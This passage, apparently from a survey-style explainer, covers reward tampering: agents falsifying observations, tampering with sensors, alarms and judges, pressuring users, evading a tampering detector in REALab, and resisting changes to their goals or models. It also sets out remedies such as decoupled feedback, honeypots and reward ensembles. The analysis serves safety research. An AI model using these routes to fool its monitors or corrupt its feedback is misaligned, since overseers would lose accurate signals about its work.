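Current-reward-function evaluation fails for the same reason. If the reward function reads observations, the agent at time $k$ maximises the expected value of

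$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(O_t;\Theta_k).$$

The agent cannot alter $\Theta_k$, but it can falsify the future observations $O_t$, and the current reward function scores a falsified observation as highly as a true one.

Everitt and colleagues give an example of falsified observations in a version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid where the agent sees only four tiles, above and to the right of it. The reward function counts the diamonds in the agent's latest observation of the goal area. One tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, which stays in the same place in the view as the agent moves. The agent gets the most reward by filling all four tiles of its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

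An agent that covers its own camera may no longer see well enough to act, which gives it some reason not to tamper. This deterrent exists only if the agent and the reward function use the same observations, so giving the reward function its own camera removes the deterrent. Similarly, Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner can falsify its reward and keep all its other information, while their goal-seeking agent has to blind itself to the world to tamper.

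### Rewarding the whole history

One remedy is to compute the reward from everything the agent has seen and done, instead of from the latest observation. This *history-based* reward can take into account that the agent visited the tile with the fake diamonds before the diamonds appeared.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a history-based reward can always avoid input tampering if some fixed rule for choosing actions reliably completes the task. In the proof, the designers write a function that gives reward only while the agent's history matches that rule. In the grid, the function would reward an agent that steps up, steps to the right and then stops, and would give no reward for any other sequence.

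Designers who can write this function already know what the agent should do, so they could program the actions directly. A useful reward function would have to detect when a task is finished, however the agent finished it, and the proof gives no method for writing one. The function also can't protect against its own replacement, because it can't penalise anything once it has been replaced. Designers would have to combine it with a method such as current-reward-function evaluation.

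### Rewarding what the agent believes

Bill Hibbard proposed basing the reward on the agent's model of the world. An agent that plans ahead typically keeps a *belief state*, which summarises what it has learned, for example as a probability for each possible state of the world. A *belief-based* reward function is computed from this summary instead of the camera image. A cleaning robot that tapes a photograph of a clean floor over its lens still believes that the floor is dirty, because it knows that the camera is showing the photograph.

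Probability theory explains more exactly why this can work, though Everitt and colleagues do not use this argument. Suppose an agent updates its beliefs correctly, and its reward is the probability it assigns to the floor being clean. The agent cannot expect looking at the floor to raise this probability, because if it did, it should already have assigned a higher one. It can raise its expected reward only by making the floor more likely to be clean.

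With several channels, the incentive to falsify observations depends on whether the designers combine the channels before or after averaging over the possible states. Suppose that two rooms each have an independent 50% chance of being clean and that the reward is the lower of the two probabilities. If the robot doesn't look, it scores 0.5. If it looks, it scores 1 when both rooms are clean and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.25, so it has a reason to cover its lens. If the designers instead take the minimum in each possible state of the rooms and then average, the robot expects 0.25 whether it looks or not, so it no longer has that reason.

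Belief-based rewards need three things, according to Everitt and colleagues:

- The reward function must interpret the belief state correctly. Otherwise the agent can score well by reaching beliefs that the function misreads.
- The belief state must track the task. A model trained to predict observations has no reason to represent anything that no future observation could reveal.
- The meaning of the belief state must stay stable. One model might write 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model might write the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function built for the first model would then reward the opposite behaviour.

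An agent that anticipates changes may therefore try to preserve its predictive model, even against training that would improve it. An agent that ignores future changes has no such goal, as long as the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. The same trade-off arises when people want to correct a reward function.

*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts that the method needs an accurate model of the world, but argues that agents without one will fail in much simpler ways. For example, an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself while drying its hair. This answers the worry about badly wrong models, but it is less convincing for a model that is accurate about pistols and slightly wrong about whether a task is finished, because the agent would remain competent while acting on that error.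 The tomato-watering experiment supports the basic idea, since the learning method needed a model that tracked the real tomatoes.

### Several sensors and their shared steps

Designers may also add sensors, so that the agent has more to falsify. How much this helps depends on the paths from the world to the channels. In the graphs below, $A$ is the agent's action, $O_1$ and $O_2$ are the data from a camera and a microphone, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two reward channels:

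$$\text{separate:}\quad A\to O_1\to R_1,\qquad A\to O_2\to R_2$$

$$\text{shared:}\quad A\to U,\qquad U\to O_1\to R_1,\qquad U\to O_2\to R_2$$

$U$ is a step that both channels pass through, such as a computer that collects data from both devices. The agent can falsify both the image and the sound with a single change to $U$ in the shared graph, but has to falsify them by different acts in the separate graph.

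The cost of falsifying every channel is the cost of the cheapest set of steps that includes at least one step on each channel's path. Suppose that tampering with the camera costs the agent 3, the microphone 4, a floor sensor 4 and any one computer 5:

| Sensors | Computers | Cheapest way to falsify every channel | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, microphone | One for each sensor | Tamper with both sensors | 7 |
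| Camera, microphone | One shared | Tamper with the computer | 5 |
| Camera, microphone, floor sensor | One for each sensor | Tamper with all three sensors | 11 |
| Camera, microphone, floor sensor | One shared | Tamper with the computer | 5 |

The third sensor adds 4 to the cost only if its path is separate. Calling the outputs "cleanliness" and "breakage" and storing them in different variables doesn't make their paths separate. Running them on separate computers may not fully separate them either, because an agent that finds a flaw in one machine can often exploit the same flaw in an identical one with little extra effort.

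The shared step can also lie outside the equipment. A clean sheet spread over a dirty floor makes the floor look clean on every camera in the room, even if each camera has its own cables and computer. The sheet would not affect a sensor that weighs the dirt in the robot's bin, because that sensor measures a different physical effect of cleaning.

### When all the measurements agree and are wrong

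Separate sensors can also reveal tampering. If an agent hacks only one of two cameras in a vault, the recordings will disagree. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues asked whether such failed attempts could help expose successful ones, in which all the measurements agree but are false.

The vault example comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a diamond, a set of cameras and a model that predicts very well what the cameras will show. The problem is to distinguish cases where the model predicts that the diamond will stay from cases where it predicts that someone will tamper with the cameras.

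Roger and colleagues built four datasets with this structure. Each example is a text with several yes-or-no measurements of one outcome. In the *trusted* examples, the measurements always match the truth. The *untrusted* examples include *fake positives*, in which every measurement is positive although the outcome did not occur. A detector may learn from the texts and measurements but never receives the true outcome for an untrusted example.

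In the vault dataset, each text is a short computer program. A list called the vault holds a diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" make changes, and the program then checks the hardest item, the shiniest item and the printed contents. In one fake positive, the robber takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, while the protector has already overwritten the other two checks. Other programs replace the whole vault with a fake that has similar properties, which can falsify the results of several checks at once.

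| Dataset | Measurements | Training examples | Fake positives among them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Hardness, shine, printed contents | 25,000 in each of 8 versions | 8% | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | Bank's website, call to the bank, transaction records | 3,825 | 13% | The best technique was far from perfect |
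| Properties of a rewritten text | Positive emotions, predictions, film references | 5,313 | 2% | The best technique beat the baselines but fell well short of the ceiling |
| Correctness of a program | 5 to 10 test cases | 113,560 | 4.5% | No technique beat the simplest baselines |

The performance of a detector trained on the true outcomes served as the ceiling. Roger and colleagues describe the vault results inconsistently, writing in one place that no technique came close to this ceiling and in another that four did.

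The technique that did best on the stories and the rewritten texts needed several measurements. The researchers first trained a language model to predict the measurements. They then trained a small classifier on the model's internal activity to separate cases where the measurements disagreed from trusted cases, where they agreed. They applied the classifier to cases where every measurement was positive, hoping that successful tampering would produce internal activity similar to that of failed tampering. The technique had little chance of working on the program dataset, because a faulty program may pass some tests and fail others without any tampering.

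The tests were easier than the real problem because the researchers constructed the tampering by hand, and no agent was trying to escape detection. They point out that an agent trained to produce good measurements has an incentive to leave no disagreements among them, which the classifier needs to learn from. They suggest that people could create examples of partial tampering, or train a model to tamper in a safer setting.

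Johnston and colleagues (2025) later studied a related problem in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They took language models that behave abnormally in response to certain cues and trained detectors to flag cases that differed substantially from the training environment. The detectors worked well on some tasks, but none was effective across all the models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such methods may suit low-stakes uses, and that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

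People also disagree about how often designers can get enough good measurements. In a LessWrong discussion titled *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a critic argues that robust and redundant measurements are impossible for most of the important tasks people want AI systems to do. Roger and colleagues are more optimistic about tasks with concrete, short-term results, such as generating electricity, which a power plant's operators can check in many ways. Roger and colleagues concede that some work, such as research whose value becomes clear only at the end, may not break down into results that anyone can measure soon enough.

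### A channel that reports tampering

Designers can also add a channel that measures tampering itself. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) suggests trip wires, which are deliberate weaknesses that people monitor so they can stop an agent that exploits one. The paper also suggests capping the reward and combining several rewards, but warns that some bad behaviour might affect all the rewards together.

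Koen Holtman, who recommended reward terms that read physical sensors in a comment on the essay by Smith and colleagues, works out the idea in more detail in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021). He gives the example of an agent that makes paperclips. A sensor counts the clips and sends the number to the agent's computer. The agent can raise the number by making clips, by altering the sensor, or by breaking into the computer and writing a larger number there. Without a limit on the number, a 1% chance of writing in $10^{10000}$ is worth more to the agent than any number of clips it could actually make.

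Holtman first caps the reward at $M$ clips per step, where $M$ is a high estimate of what the agent could ever make, such as 5,000. With a discount factor $\gamma$, tampering can then never be worth more than $B=M/(1-\gamma)$. He also surrounds the counting sensor and the computer with safety zones, monitored by devices like those in a burglar alarm. The reward for each step becomes

$$\min(M,\ \text{clips counted})-\beta B\cdot(\text{breach signal}),$$

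where the breach signal is 1 while an alarm sensor detects an intrusion and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent has a plan to break in with a 99% chance of avoiding detection. With $\beta=200$, the 1% chance of an alarm costs it $2B$ on average, which is more than the plan can gain. Because Holtman sets the penalty against everything the agent could ever gain, small gains cannot add up to more than the penalty, as they could under Nayebi's weighted rewards.

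The agent now has a reason to attack the alarm. To counter this, Holtman places the alarm sensors inside the zones they guard, so that an agent approaching them should set them off. He also protects their data with encryption and a regular signal that would reveal a cut cable. By the time the agent could falsify later readings, it would already have incurred a penalty larger than all its future gains. The protection fails if the agent can silence the alarm from outside the zone.

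Designers also can't solve this by making the penalty enormous. If $M$ is 5,000 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, then $B$ is 500,000 clips and one step of alarm incurs a penalty of 100 million. Removing a 1 in 20,000 chance of an accidental alarm would be worth as much to the agent as a full step of maximum production. Holtman warns that an agent with a very high penalty would divert resources from its work to building defences around the zones, which could endanger bystanders.

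He therefore adds a *honeypot*, a button in a safety zone of its own. Pressing it gives a reward greater than $B$, and triggering its alarm brings a penalty larger than that reward but smaller than the penalty for an alarm in the other zones. An agent that finds an easy way to fool the alarms should use it on the button first, and pressing the button shuts the agent down. The agent has no reason to disable the shutdown beforehand, because it plans with a model of the world deliberately altered so that the shutdown does not affect its score. The honeypot is meant to expose the first alarm failure rather than prevent it. It works only if the agent goes to the button first and the method that fools the other alarms also fools the button's alarm.

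This assumes that the agent predicts the alarms correctly. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) describes a factory agent that paints pink polka dots on a robot and wrongly predicts that the robot has only a 0.027% chance per step of triggering the alarm. With $\beta=200$, the expected penalty would be about 5% of $B$ for each step inside the zone, which may not deter a short visit. The alarm would work, but the agent would learn this only after the robot had entered. Holtman considers such an error unlikely and accepts that no design can make the computer absolutely secure.

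The zones also cannot stop the agent from staging a false scene for the production sensor to record, if it can do so from outside. Holtman leaves this possibility open. His remedy is to let people correct the reward function through an input terminal when they discover the deception. An extra reward term compensates the agent for each correction, so it has no reason to delay the discovery. But to discover that the cars or paperclips are missing, people still need evidence that does not come from the sensor.

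## Treating several signals as evidence about one goal

An agent with several reward channels could treat each reading as evidence about one goal that it cannot observe directly, rather than combining the readings into a score and maximising it. For example, a doctor uses a thermometer reading as evidence about a patient's health. Cooling the thermometer lowers the reading but not the fever, so a doctor who wants the patient to recover has no reason to do it. If the agent suspects that a reading is false, it could look for evidence elsewhere, as people do with a suspect sensor. It can still go wrong if it cannot tell which readings are false.

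### When each place reports only on itself

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, model the problem as a *corrupt reward Markov decision process*. Every state $s$ has an intended reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, which they call the true reward. The agent sees only the observed reward

$$\hat R(s)=C_s(\dot R(s)),$$

where the corruption function $C_s$ can differ from state to state. In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so the shower shows a reward of 1 whatever it is really worth. The model treats bugs, sensor faults and deliberate tampering alike. It measures an agent's failure by its *regret*, which is how much less intended reward it collects than an agent that knew its world completely.

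If there are no limits on how the reward can be corrupted, no agent can do well in every possible world. Everitt and colleagues prove that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret any agent could have. For each possible world, there is another in which an intended reward of $r$ becomes $1-r$ and the corruption changes so that the agent's observations stay the same. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds, and if it earns an intended reward of 0.9 per step in one, it earns 0.1 in the other. The robot might distrust the shower and bake cakes instead, but the reward for cakes could be the false one.

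Limiting the number of corrupt states does not help much by itself. Suppose ten states show rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, at most two of them are corrupt, and the agent can go to any state and stay there. It explores them all and settles on the one showing 1. Given these observations, that state's true reward could be 0.1, and the true reward of the state showing 0.1 could be 1. If so, the agent gets 0.9 less true reward than it could at every step.

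An agent that maximises observed reward makes this mistake, but an agent that treats observed reward only as evidence and maximises its best estimate of the intended reward can make it too. After visiting every state, this second agent still prefers one of them, and nothing it can observe would reveal whether that state is corrupt. The theorem concerns the worst world the agent might be in. If the second agent's initial beliefs are accurate, it still does as well as possible on average, but it cannot check those beliefs.

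### Letting other places report

The difficulty arises because each state is the only source of information about its own reward. If a corrupt state gives an inflated reward, the agent gets no evidence to contradict it. Everitt and colleagues therefore study *decoupled feedback*, where an agent in one state can receive information about the reward of another. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

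Suppose, in an invented case, that there are three rooms, that rewards are either 0 or 1, and that at most one room falsifies the reports the robot receives there:

| Where the robot is | Report on the kitchen | Report on the hall | Report on the shower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hall | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shower | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Majority | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At most one room can be corrupt, so the majority must be right. An ordinary learner would get only each room's report on itself, which is 1 for the kitchen, 0 for the hall and 1 for the shower. Either all three reports are true or any one of them is false, so four sets of intended rewards would fit.

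In general, let $q$ be the largest number of corrupt states. The agent can recover every intended reward if, for each state, at least one of these holds:

- a state known to be safe reports on it;
- more than $2q$ states report on it.

A safe state's report is correct by assumption. Among more than $2q$ reports, at most $q$ are false, so the correct ones form a majority and agree with one another. Fewer reports are sometimes enough. If there are two rooms and at most one is corrupt, two matching reports must be true, but if the reports differ, the robot cannot tell which to believe.

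Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can collect all the reports it needs in a finite expected time, after which its average regret per step can fall to zero. Their bound on this time comes from random exploration and is very loose. With three rooms, four actions and an average of two steps between the most distant rooms, the bound is about 55,000 steps.

If this agent knows which reporter is safe, it can use the safe report to correct the false ones. A safe reporter is therefore more useful here than a secured channel is under a minimum rule, where the channel only caps the score.

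Ordinary reinforcement learning meets the conditions only if nothing is corrupt. Everitt and colleagues expect two other sources to do better. Stories about human life can describe almost any situation and reach the agent almost anywhere, so the agent can learn about each situation from many states. Careful human evaluations can take place in a laboratory that the designers have made safe.

Learning from a person's behaviour is a borderline case, because people's actions mostly give information about the situations they can reach from where they are. In one example, a robot can choose either of two rooms or let a person influence where it goes next. In the second room, it always sees the person apparently trying to keep it there. The person may want this, or may want the robot in the first room while a broken sensor makes the robot misread the signal. If the person succeeds only half the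 time in either case, both explanations predict the same observations, and the first room provides no evidence that could correct a misreading. The robot considers a working sensor more likely than a broken one, so it stays in the second room, which is the worst possible result if the sensor is broken.

The argument depends most on the assumption that corruption is limited. This assumption fits faulty sensors, whose errors depend on where the agent is, better than it fits biased evaluators, because someone who misjudges showers may do so from every room. Everitt and colleagues recommend combining different kinds of evidence, as people do when they learn from pleasure and pain, watching others, stories and their parents.

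### Choosing at random when reports cannot be checked

An agent with only one report on each state can still limit the damage by optimising less. A *quantilising* agent, based on Jessica Taylor's work, explores first, then picks at random from the states whose observed reward is at least $\delta$ and stays there. If good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones, it will probably pick a good one.

Suppose there are $N$ states, and that at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of them reach the threshold. In the worst case, $q$ of those are corrupt and worth nothing, and the rest are worth exactly $\delta$. The agent's average regret is then at most

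$$1-\delta\left(1-\frac{q}{(1-\delta)N}\right).$$

A higher threshold raises the value of a good pick but leaves fewer good states to outnumber the corrupt ones. The best compromise is $\delta=1-\sqrt{q/N}$, which limits the regret to $1-(1-\sqrt{q/N})^2$. If one state in a thousand is corrupt, this limit is about 0.06.

In the conference version of *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, the researchers tested this on a small grid. Goal tiles were worth 0.9 and empty tiles 0.1. One corrupt tile showed 1 but was worth 0. Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps:

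| Agent | Average observed reward | Average intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| Softmax (prefers better actions but often takes others) | 0.657 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, $\delta=0.2$ | 0.918 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, $\delta=0.5$ | 0.926 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, $\delta=0.8$ | 0.915 | 0.765 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilising agents usually avoided this. Their averages imply that they settled on the corrupt tile in roughly 18, 26 and 15 of the 100 runs, and on a goal tile in the others. Softmax also acts at random, but it did badly because it randomises over single moves and keeps returning to the tile it values most.

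The odds that a quantilising agent picks a false option depend on how many there are. One broken tile is a reasonable model of a bug, but an agent that could tamper in nine ways and do the job in one would tamper nine times out of ten if it quantilised over those ten options. Everitt and colleagues also define a version of the quantiliser for tasks where an agent cannot stay in one place, but they consider it unsuitable for practical use because it has to evaluate every fixed policy.

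### An agent that may not expect to be persuaded

An agent that learns its goal from a signal still has a reason to tamper if it can change what it will later believe the goal to be. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a chess program that assigns probability 2/3 to its goal being to win and 1/3 to its goal being to lose. It can reach a neutral position, worth 0 under either goal, or a lost position, worth −1 if the goal is to win and +1 if the goal is to lose. It can also alter its reward sensor so that the sensor always shows +1.

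Suppose the program treats every sensor reading as accurate. A reading of +1 in a lost position then fits only the goal of losing. If the program loses and rigs the sensor to read +1, it will become certain that losing was the goal, and it will have scored 1 on that goal. The neutral position scores 0, so the program loses on purpose and tampers with the sensor. Everitt and Hutter prove that such an agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser does.

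Their remedy compares two forecasts. $B(r\mid s)$ is the probability that the sensor will show $r$ in state $s$, allowing for any tampering. $C(r\mid s)$ is the probability that the state is really worth $r$, according to the agent's present beliefs about its goal. The agent may take an action only if

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)$$

for every reward $r$ and every state $s$ the action might lead to. With the sensor fixed, the first forecast gives +1 a probability of 1 in the lost position, while the second gives 1/3, so the program may not fix the sensor and lose. If it leaves the sensor alone, a lost position is worth $\tfrac23(-1)+\tfrac13(1)=-\tfrac13$, and the program prefers the neutral position.

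The agent can still learn. As with a belief-based reward, it may expect a reading to change its mind, but it can't predict in which direction. In the chess program, the two sets of beliefs can disagree about a fixed sensor, so Everitt and Hutter have to impose the limit as a rule.

They also considered a simpler design that scores each future by the agent's present beliefs about its goal. Such an agent would have no reason to bias the evidence, but it would avoid learning because, like a change-anticipating agent, it would try to keep its goal as it is.

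The rule does not exclude every false signal. If the program considered winning and losing equally likely to be its goal, a sensor that swapped +1 and −1 would pass, because each reading in a lost position would still have a probability of one half. The agent has no incentive to install such a sensor, but the rule would not stop it from doing so by accident. Everitt and Hutter assume that tampering usually takes some effort, so an agent with nothing to gain from it will leave the sensor alone.

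The method depends mostly on the assumption that the two forecasts agree whenever nobody has tampered. Designers could arrange this by finding a few states they know to be untampered and adjusting the agent's beliefs about the goal so that the forecasts agree there. In a toy experiment with ten possible goals and seven reward levels, two well-chosen states were enough. The ordinary agent always chose a state whose sensor was stuck at the maximum. Under most settings, the restricted agent's permitted actions led only to states with a working sensor. The theory covers only a single action followed by a single reward. Everitt and Hutter leave open how closely the forecasts must match, and since the rule requires exact equality, a small mismatch could also forbid actions that don't involve tampering.

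### Learning the intended reward directly

In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues use causal diagrams to work out what an agent gains by influencing its sources of information. Let $D$ be a user's answers about the task and $\Theta_*$ the parameters of the intended reward, which the agent never sees. In *direct learning*, the agent maximises the intended reward $R$ and uses the answers only to estimate it:

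$$A_1\to D\to A_2\to R,\qquad \Theta_*\to D,\qquad \Theta_*\to R.$$

The agent takes an earlier action $A_1$ and a later action $A_2$. Here the answers $D$ affect the reward only through $A_2$, so the agent's only reason to influence them is to make them more informative. In ordinary systems, the answers also set the reward function that scores the agent, which adds a path from $D$ to the reward that the agent can exploit.

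An invented example shows how much the agent's incentive to tamper depends on its understanding of the user's answers. A user wants either rocks or diamonds, with equal probability. Delivering the right object scores 1, delivering the wrong one scores −1, and carrying diamonds subtracts 0.3. If the agent asks which object the user wants, the user answers correctly 90% of the time. The agent could instead pressure the user into answering "rocks".

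| What the agent does | It knows that pressure makes the answer worthless | It trusts the answer as much as a free one |
|---|---|---|
| Asks honestly | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Pressures the user into saying "rocks" | 0 | 0.8 |

Asking honestly earns an average of 0.8 before subtracting the penalty for carrying diamonds, which applies half the time. An agent that understands the effect of pressure would learn nothing from a forced answer, so it asks honestly. An agent that trusts a forced answer expects to become 90% sure that the user wants rocks, which it can carry without penalty, so it applies pressure, but its actual average result would be 0. Direct learning therefore removes the incentive to bias the data only if the agent has a correct model of how answers depend on what the user wants and on what the agent has done. The conditions for decoupled feedback serve the same purpose, since they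 let the agent identify which reports it can trust.

With a *counterfactual reward function*, the agent instead maximises the reward function that the user's answers would have produced if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy, such as only waiting for instructions. The agent's actual behaviour cannot change what would have happened under that policy, so it gains nothing by pressuring the user. In the example, the agent would need to learn what the user would have said freely, and forcing an answer would not reveal that.

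Both methods still give the agent an incentive to gather information, which may cause harm. For example, an agent could read the user's private messages to learn more about what the user wants. The counterfactual method requires the agent to know only what the user would have said, not what the user really wants, but it needs a causal model good enough to predict an event that never took place. It also relies on the user giving good answers under the harmless policy. If the user would have been wrong about diamonds in that case, and changes their mind only after seeing the agent at work, the agent has no reason to follow the new opinion.

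### Asking about one action while taking another

Most of these proposals had little testing in environments where an agent could physically disturb its feedback. For such tests, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, built a simulated three-dimensional world where an agent collects apples and has no protected reward signal. The simulator stores each item of feedback in a *register* made of two blocks, and the distance between them represents the feedback's value. The agent can push or carry the blocks like any other object. Moving one block falsifies the next reading, and moving the other falsifies all later ones.

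Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, used the simulator to test a new form of decoupled feedback. A supervisor scores how good an action would be, taking its long-term effects into account, so the agent can choose the action with the highest expected approval without planning ahead. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor to score the other, and learns only from that score.

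Suppose that an agent can work, which the supervisor scores at 1, or tamper, which the supervisor scores at 0 but which adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives next. At present it chooses each half the time:

| | Work | Tamper |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's approval | 1 | 0 |
| Feedback if the agent asks about the action it takes | 1 | 10 |
| Average feedback if it asks about a separate action | 6 | 5 |

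When the agent draws the two actions separately, tampering raises the feedback for both questions by the same average amount, so the feedback for work is still higher by 1. Uesato and colleagues prove that the expected update to the agent's policy is then the same as it would be without tampering. The proof assumes that tampering adds a fixed amount regardless of the question. They consider this assumption too strong for many real settings.

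An agent could break that assumption by making the supervisor praise tampering specifically. If tampering adds 10 only to answers about tampering, and the agent tampers with probability $p$, those answers average $10p$, compared with 1 for answers about work. Learning then favours tampering if $p$ exceeds 10%, but discourages it below that. Uesato and colleagues also suspect that the protection holds when such actions are rare enough, but they leave the proof to later work.

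In the main task, small apples were worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 lay behind a door that the agent could unlock by standing on a sensor, and collecting the large apple ended the episode. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if, at any point, the feedback the agent read differed by more than 10 from the feedback sent.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average intended reward |
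|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary learner with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Learner with protected feedback, for comparison | 6% | 14.8 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly instead of estimating a value for each action. With these methods, decoupling reduced tampering to the level of the agent with protected feedback, which disturbed the blocks only by accident. Q-learning needed an extra correction because the agent asks about some actions more often than others. Without this correction, tampering rose from 12% to 19% of episodes.

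Much of the improvement appeared even without decoupling. Agents that learned from approval but asked about the action they took tampered far less than the ordinary learner, because they did not plan ahead to create opportunities to tamper. They gathered apples until their route passed a register and then picked it up. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. But approval also gave these agents much better information than an ordinary reward. The approval came from a network that had already learned the task from protected rewards, so the experiment assumed a supervisor who knew how good every action was. The results are also averages of only two training runs per agent.

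The results with the tampering detector are a reason to be cautious about trip wires. The researchers trained the detector on examples of tampering and tested it on an agent it had not seen, where it caught every episode that contained tampering. They then penalised a new agent whenever the detector raised an alarm. This agent learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the alarm that would have ended the episode.

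Decoupled approval also takes more human effort, because a supervisor who scores an action that never happens has to imagine its consequences. Uesato and colleagues compare their method with Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke's *counterfactual oracles*, question-answering systems that train only on answers the supervisor never reads. Both methods keep feedback separate from the action that could corrupt it, and both need only one feedback channel.

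### When the reporters make the same mistakes

A majority of reports is useful only if the reporters do not fail together. Suppose that three judges each approve 10% of bad answers. If their errors are independent, two or more of them are wrong about a bad answer with probability

$$3(0.1)^2(0.9)+(0.1)^3=0.028.$$

If all their errors have the same cause, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and two of the judges add nothing. Real judges are likely to fall somewhere in between. The middle column below assumes that a common cause makes every judge wrong 5% of the time, and that each judge makes enough further errors of its own to reach 10%:

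| Number of judges | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, about half the errors shared | Majority wrong, all errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% | 10% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 5.0% | 10% |

Adding judges soon stops helping when the judges share some of their errors, because more judges can't correct for a cause that affects them all. Similarly, if several cameras send their images through one computer, a fault in that computer can affect every image.

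These figures apply to answers that arrive by chance, but an agent trained to win approval searches for answers that pass. If it tries 100 different bad answers, the probability that at least one gets past three independent judges is about 94%. Nine independent judges reduce this to about 9%, but a more capable agent can try more answers, and after 1,000 tries the probability is back up to 59%. If the nine judges share half their errors, the probability is over 99% after only 100 tries.

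An agent that can tamper with the judges does not have to wait for them to make a mistake, because it can corrupt the two that are easiest to reach. Making the third judge incorruptible does not help if the other two can outvote it. The condition for decoupled feedback avoids this problem only when the agent knows which report is safe and trusts it over the majority. If nobody knows which reports are safe, $2q+1$ reports protect against $q$ corrupt ones, but an agent that can corrupt $q+1$ can produce any verdict.

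Language-model developers face the search problem with *reward models*, networks trained on people's comparisons of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. A language model trained hard against one reward model can find answers that the reward model overrates. An *ensemble* scores each answer with several reward models and combines the scores, for instance by taking their average or minimum. Developers hope that if one reward model overrates an answer, the others will not.

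In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste and colleagues compared a single reward model with ensembles that gave low scores to answers their members disagreed about. They used a separate reward model as a stand-in for people's real preferences. When the system generated many answers and kept the highest-scoring one, the ensembles almost eliminated the loss of quality caused by optimizing too strongly for the reward model's score. In reinforcement learning, the ensembles reduced that loss, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the original language model prevented the rest.

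Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion the same year in *Helping or Herding?* They found that ensembles did better than single reward models, and better still when the members had separate initial training on general text instead of differing only in the last stage of training. But some exploits still worked against the whole ensemble because every member made similar errors. Disagreement can be a sign that an answer is unreliable only if at least one member judges it correctly, and separately trained models that learn from the same comparisons can pick up the same mistakes.

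## Whether animals and trained models seize a reward signal within reach

The calculations so far assume an agent that pursues its observed reward. Training uses reward to change an agent's behaviour, but that doesn't necessarily make reward the agent's goal. If reward isn't its goal, the agent may leave an unguarded reward signal alone even when it could get more reward by seizing the signal.

### Whether training makes reward the goal

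Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that reward does not usually become a trained agent's goal. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the robot's recent actions, such as those for recognising rubbish and reaching for it. It does not strengthen a plan for the robot to press the button, because the robot has never had such a plan just before a reward.

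Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it would reliably rather get the reward without doing the task than do the task without getting the reward. He expects a robot that has learned to care about rubbish to refuse to press the button, because pressing it would strengthen the robot's tendency to press it again, and the robot would then clear away less rubbish. A change-anticipating agent preserves its reward function for a similar reason, but this robot would be protecting the goals it had learned, whatever its reward function was.

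Turner argues that agents in the real world cannot try every action and survive, so proofs that reinforcement learning finds the policy with the highest reward don't apply to them. He gives the example of a person who never takes a very rewarding drug and so never learns to seek it. He also argues that training doesn't have to produce agents that pursue reward just because it selects agents that get a lot of it. If the goal in a training maze is always the only red object, training selects for agents that pursue red objects as much as for agents that pursue reward.

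He grants that hitting the button by chance early in training will teach a robot to hit it again, so he recommends keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee what pressing it would do.

Turner was writing about methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without a model of the world. According to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the pseudonymous writer gwern disagreed, holding that reward is the goal for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. An agent that predicts the reward from each plan and picks the plan with the highest prediction pursues reward by design. Much of the dispute is therefore about how closely advanced systems will resemble such a planner.

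Turner now considers language models more likely to become reward optimisers than he did in 2022. Their pretraining data includes text about reward, so a thought about getting reward can occur early in reinforcement learning and grow stronger. He still predicts that standard training will not produce reward optimisers by itself.

### How much value the signal acquires

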